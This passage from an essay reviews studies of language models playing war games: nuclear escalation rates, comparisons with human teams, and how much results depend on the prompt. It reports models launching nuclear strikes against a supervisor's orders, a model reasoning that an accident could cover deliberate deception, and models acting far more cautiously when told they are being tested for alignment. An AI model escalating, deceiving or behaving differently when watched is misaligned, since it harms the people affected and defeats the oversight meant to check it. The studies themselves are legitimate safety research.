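Outsiders can ask the same question only if organisers publish enough. The Pentagon does not require standard reporting of what its games found or cost, according to ARI. Researchers have shown that much more openness is possible. SIGNAL's designers published the game manual and an account of their design decisions, and the team behind *Human vs. Machine* released its data, code and materials except for information that would violate the players' privacy. To judge a game about AI and war, a reader would need to know:

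- who paid for it, what question they wanted answered, and whether they could change the report;
- how many people played and in how many teams, what jobs and nationalities they had, who played the adversary, and which invited officials sent substitutes;
- the full scenario, including how well the AI system was supposed to work and which events the organisers had scripted before play;
- whether players could do anything they liked or had to choose from a list, and what was on the list;
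- who decided the results of their moves, by what method, and whether anyone reversed a ruling or restarted the game;
- how many times the organisers ran the game, including trial runs and abandoned ones, and what they changed in between;
- every comparison they made between groups, including those that showed no difference, and whether they counted players or teams;
- what the organisers expected to happen, written down before play;
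- what the players decided and why, including those who disagreed, kept apart from the organisers' own conclusions;
- what the organisers withheld, and whether it could change how a reader interprets the result.

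## Can language models take the players' place?

Unlike human players, language models never send substitutes, and thousands of them can play at once. Testing many versions of an AI weapon on human teams could take decades, whereas League and Dawson expect AI players to play hundreds of games in hours. A model also starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so a designer can change one feature, such as the weapon's accuracy, and replay the game without the players' past experience affecting their choices.

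People make three different claims for such games, and often run them together:

- Models predict what leaders would do.
- Models show what AI advisers would recommend.
- Models help designers find scenarios worth playing.

A language model that uses nuclear weapons in a war game far more readily than any president would is a poor substitute for a president. The game may still be a useful warning about the model, or give a designer an idea for a crisis scenario.

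### How a game without people works

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single language model run eight invented nations at once. Each prompt tells the model that it makes military and foreign policy decisions for one nation, describes that nation's history and goals, and says the model's actions will have real-world consequences. It doesn't mention a simulation. The game lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. In each turn, the model writes private reasoning and then picks up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It can also send messages. A separate model, GPT-3.5, adjudicates by describing the results of the actions. The next prompt includes that description and usually a record of past actions, which serve as the players' memory.

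The researchers score each action by how much it escalates the conflict: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They add up each nation's points for the turn, then average the totals across the eight nations. One nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing.

Rivera and colleagues ran ten games of each of three scenarios with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, which contained no conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 over the game, and about one in 500 of its actions was nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. GPT-4-Base once justified using them with the words "We have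 it! Let's use it", and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear.

The escalation score can mislead because it adds up actions, so a model can score higher just by acting more often. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 even though it sometimes attacked and occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions. No people played the game, so the results can't show whether people would have escalated less than the models.

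Newer models have long since replaced all five. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models, which include Claude 3.5 and o1, are now old too.

### The same crisis with and without people

*Human vs. Machine* gave three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the script of Hoover's game about a misfire in the Taiwan Strait. For each game, one model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then the team's decisions. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, how often GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from how often the human experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could easily have missed real differences, so the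 true match is probably worse. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, resembled people least, which is a reason not to assume that progress in AI will close the gap.

GPT-3.5 was more willing than GPT-4 or GPT-4o to fire at Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than people to let the AI choose targets while a person decided whether to fire. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the matter, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions. Yet the models chose more aggressive actions when they wrote a longer discussion first, although the length of the discussion should matter much less than whether the players are pacifists.

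In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the same scenario to compare a human council with an unmodified GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, report that the human council was more aggressive. It threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 favoured high-level diplomacy. The institute's staff played China against each separately. They backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 they attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

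This one game does not show that toughness works, especially since Americans played China and the organisers had not fully separated those players from the human council's discussions. GPT-4 also came across very differently than it did in Hoover's game. At George Mason the model wrote its own recommendations, whereas in Hoover's game it had to imitate a human team and choose from a list. Either difference, or chance, might explain the contrast.

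### Nuclear crises at King's College London

By 2026 both the models and the games were more sophisticated. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games at King's College London, with 329 turns in all. Each turn has three phases:

1. The model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
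2. It forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will actually do, which may be different.

Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, which run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each side can see its opponent's last five turns and remembers serious deceptions for longer.

The software also simulates accidents. When a model makes a nuclear move, even a verbal threat, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software replaces it with something more extreme, and only the side responsible is told that this was an accident. Claude reasoned in one game that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". It saw an advantage in letting its rival believe the escalation was deliberate, whereas the government in the Thailand role-play wanted to prove that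 its weapon had misfired and couldn't.

At least one side used nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent. Payne also reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened strategic attack in 76 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne calls the results "sobering".

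The figure for nuclear use may be too high. Payne counts every choice at or above "Limited Nuclear Use" on his ladder, but two of the higher options, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", are threats, so a model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a tactical weapon.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but the published rules had no penalty for civilian deaths. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had crossed the threshold for nuclear use, and then they counted in full. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing warned that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and added that "Success requires decisive nuclear action".

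The most worrying result is that GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The evidence supports this, though he acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

### Where the escalation comes from

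League and Dawson had AI players act as two nuclear powers in a border dispute, and expected them to escalate. The players set their own goals and could make any move, and they found ways out of the crisis. They did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The conflict turned nuclear after League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

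League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals designers set rather than from the models' dispositions. They played only a few games of each version. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, open goals and open moves, and they say they can't tell which mattered. But nuclear use occurred when Red was given a goal, even though players could still make any move they liked, so it doesn't require a fixed menu. League and Dawson want to run a few hundred games with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

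Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts officials express in private probably don't reach the training data. This is plausible, but training alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved differently in Payne's games with and without a deadline. Perhaps models learn the logic of escalation from training and apply it when a prompt makes losing unacceptable.

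Prompts also matter in less extreme crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that primed them with coercion. Mistral Large 3's escalation rate rose from 5 per cent of rounds to 21 per cent.

### Would leaders do the same?

None of these studies compares a model with a real leader. *Human vs. Machine* compares models with experts who were standing in for leaders. Predicting a president's decision this way requires assuming that the model resembles the expert and that the expert resembles the president. As with human stand-ins, playing more games won't correct an error that all the games share.

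*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a George Mason University test of whether a model can at least play a convincing adversary. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against a Russia run by "ChatGPT 4.0", already an old model. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés recognised Russian habits in this mixture of pressure and deniability, and disagreed about how to respond.

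Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or took the disproportionate risks they expect from the Kremlin. The prompt probably explains much of this, because it penalized escalation. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and his models constantly made nuclear threats, so the models' behavior in both games matched the incentives the designers set.

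Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader, including his tolerance for risk and what is likely to provoke him. The models in *Human vs. Machine* ignored whether players were pacifists, but newer models may be better at using a profile. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini, in that role, wrote that this reputation was "a tool, not just a trait". But to write an accurate profile of Vladimir Putin in a crisis, the designer would already have to know much of what the game was supposed to predict. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

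The claim that models can predict leaders' decisions therefore has very little support. It is also hard to test against history, because models were trained on accounts of it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that correctly predicts Kennedy's choices in the Cuban missile crisis may likewise be reproducing its training data.

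### What would an AI adviser recommend?

Games played by models are more relevant here because the models themselves are the object of study. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat these games as war games, but they accept that we can learn about models from them. League and Dawson would count such games as war games because they expect people and AI to make more decisions together.

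But Payne's models commanded states, whereas an adviser makes recommendations that a person may reject. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

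GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it crossed Payne's nuclear threshold in 64 per cent of its games. This differs from the other study's result partly because each game contains many decisions. GPT-5.2's games lasted about 20 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about a third of such games. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules, from opponents that provoked GPT-5.2, and from the fact that Payne counted threats as use.

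A single answer also reveals little about a model. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This would be a serious fault in an adviser, because an official could repeat a question until the model gave the answer he or she wanted. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

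The advice also varied by country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Their fixed list of answers also left out some advice. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

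A model may also behave differently when told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest in any of these studies, though both companies have since released newer ones. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut the average rating from 21 to 7 and lowered the ratings of all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success influenced 17 of the models most when the sentence was absent, but civilian casualties influenced 12 of them most when it was included.

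A defence ministry that included such a sentence in its safety tests could therefore approve an adviser that is much more willing to recommend war once it is in use. However, Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would recognise one unaided. The mention of human values might also have had the same effect on its own. A model that realises it is in a war game could become more careful, because someone is judging it, or more reckless, because nobody will die. Rivera and colleagues didn't tell their models that they were in a simulation, but naming the nations after colours may have revealed this.

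These studies are good evidence that a model's advice on war depends heavily on the prompt and varies between runs, but not of how often a particular adviser would recommend escalation, since the armed forces would give it their own instructions, documents and tools. They also offer little evidence of whether anyone would follow the advice, because none of the studies of models gave human players an AI adviser to consult during the game. The human council at George Mason said afterwards that it would often have adopted GPT-4's additional suggestions, whereas the players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise gave little weight to what AI told them. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, but an AI adviser can still influence them.

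### Can models find scenarios that people miss?

The claim that language models can supply useful ideas needs the least evidence, because a designer can use one good idea from a model that is wrong about everything else. At George Mason, GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support, none of which the human council had considered. In the Arctic game, the model invented a legal concept, a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the drilling platform, and the NATO players had to debate how to answer a claim that sounded plausible but had no real basis.

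The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty the model cited doesn't provide for such zones. That error arguably made the game more realistic, since governments also make bad legal arguments. But the model also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. Someone who knows the subject has to check such details before the players see them.

Schelling's theorem concerns ideas that would never occur to one person, and a model may well supply some of them. But models learn from what people have already written, so they may share the blind spots of the strategists in their training data. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a failure of strategic imagination among five ways war games with language models go wrong. The studies above give examples of useful suggestions, but they don't measure how often a model suggests something that a second group of experts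 would have missed.

Panda and Reddie think models are most useful for supporting games played by humans. A model can draft injects, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, look for contradictions in a scenario and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards, none of which requires it to decide as a president would. They would also let models help with adjudication. This is riskier because a bad ruling in the middle of a game affects every move that follows, while organisers can discard a bad inject before play. Matlin warns that a model's language can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world, as it did in Rivera's game. He thinks such games should for now be used to test the models themselves, and that none should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.
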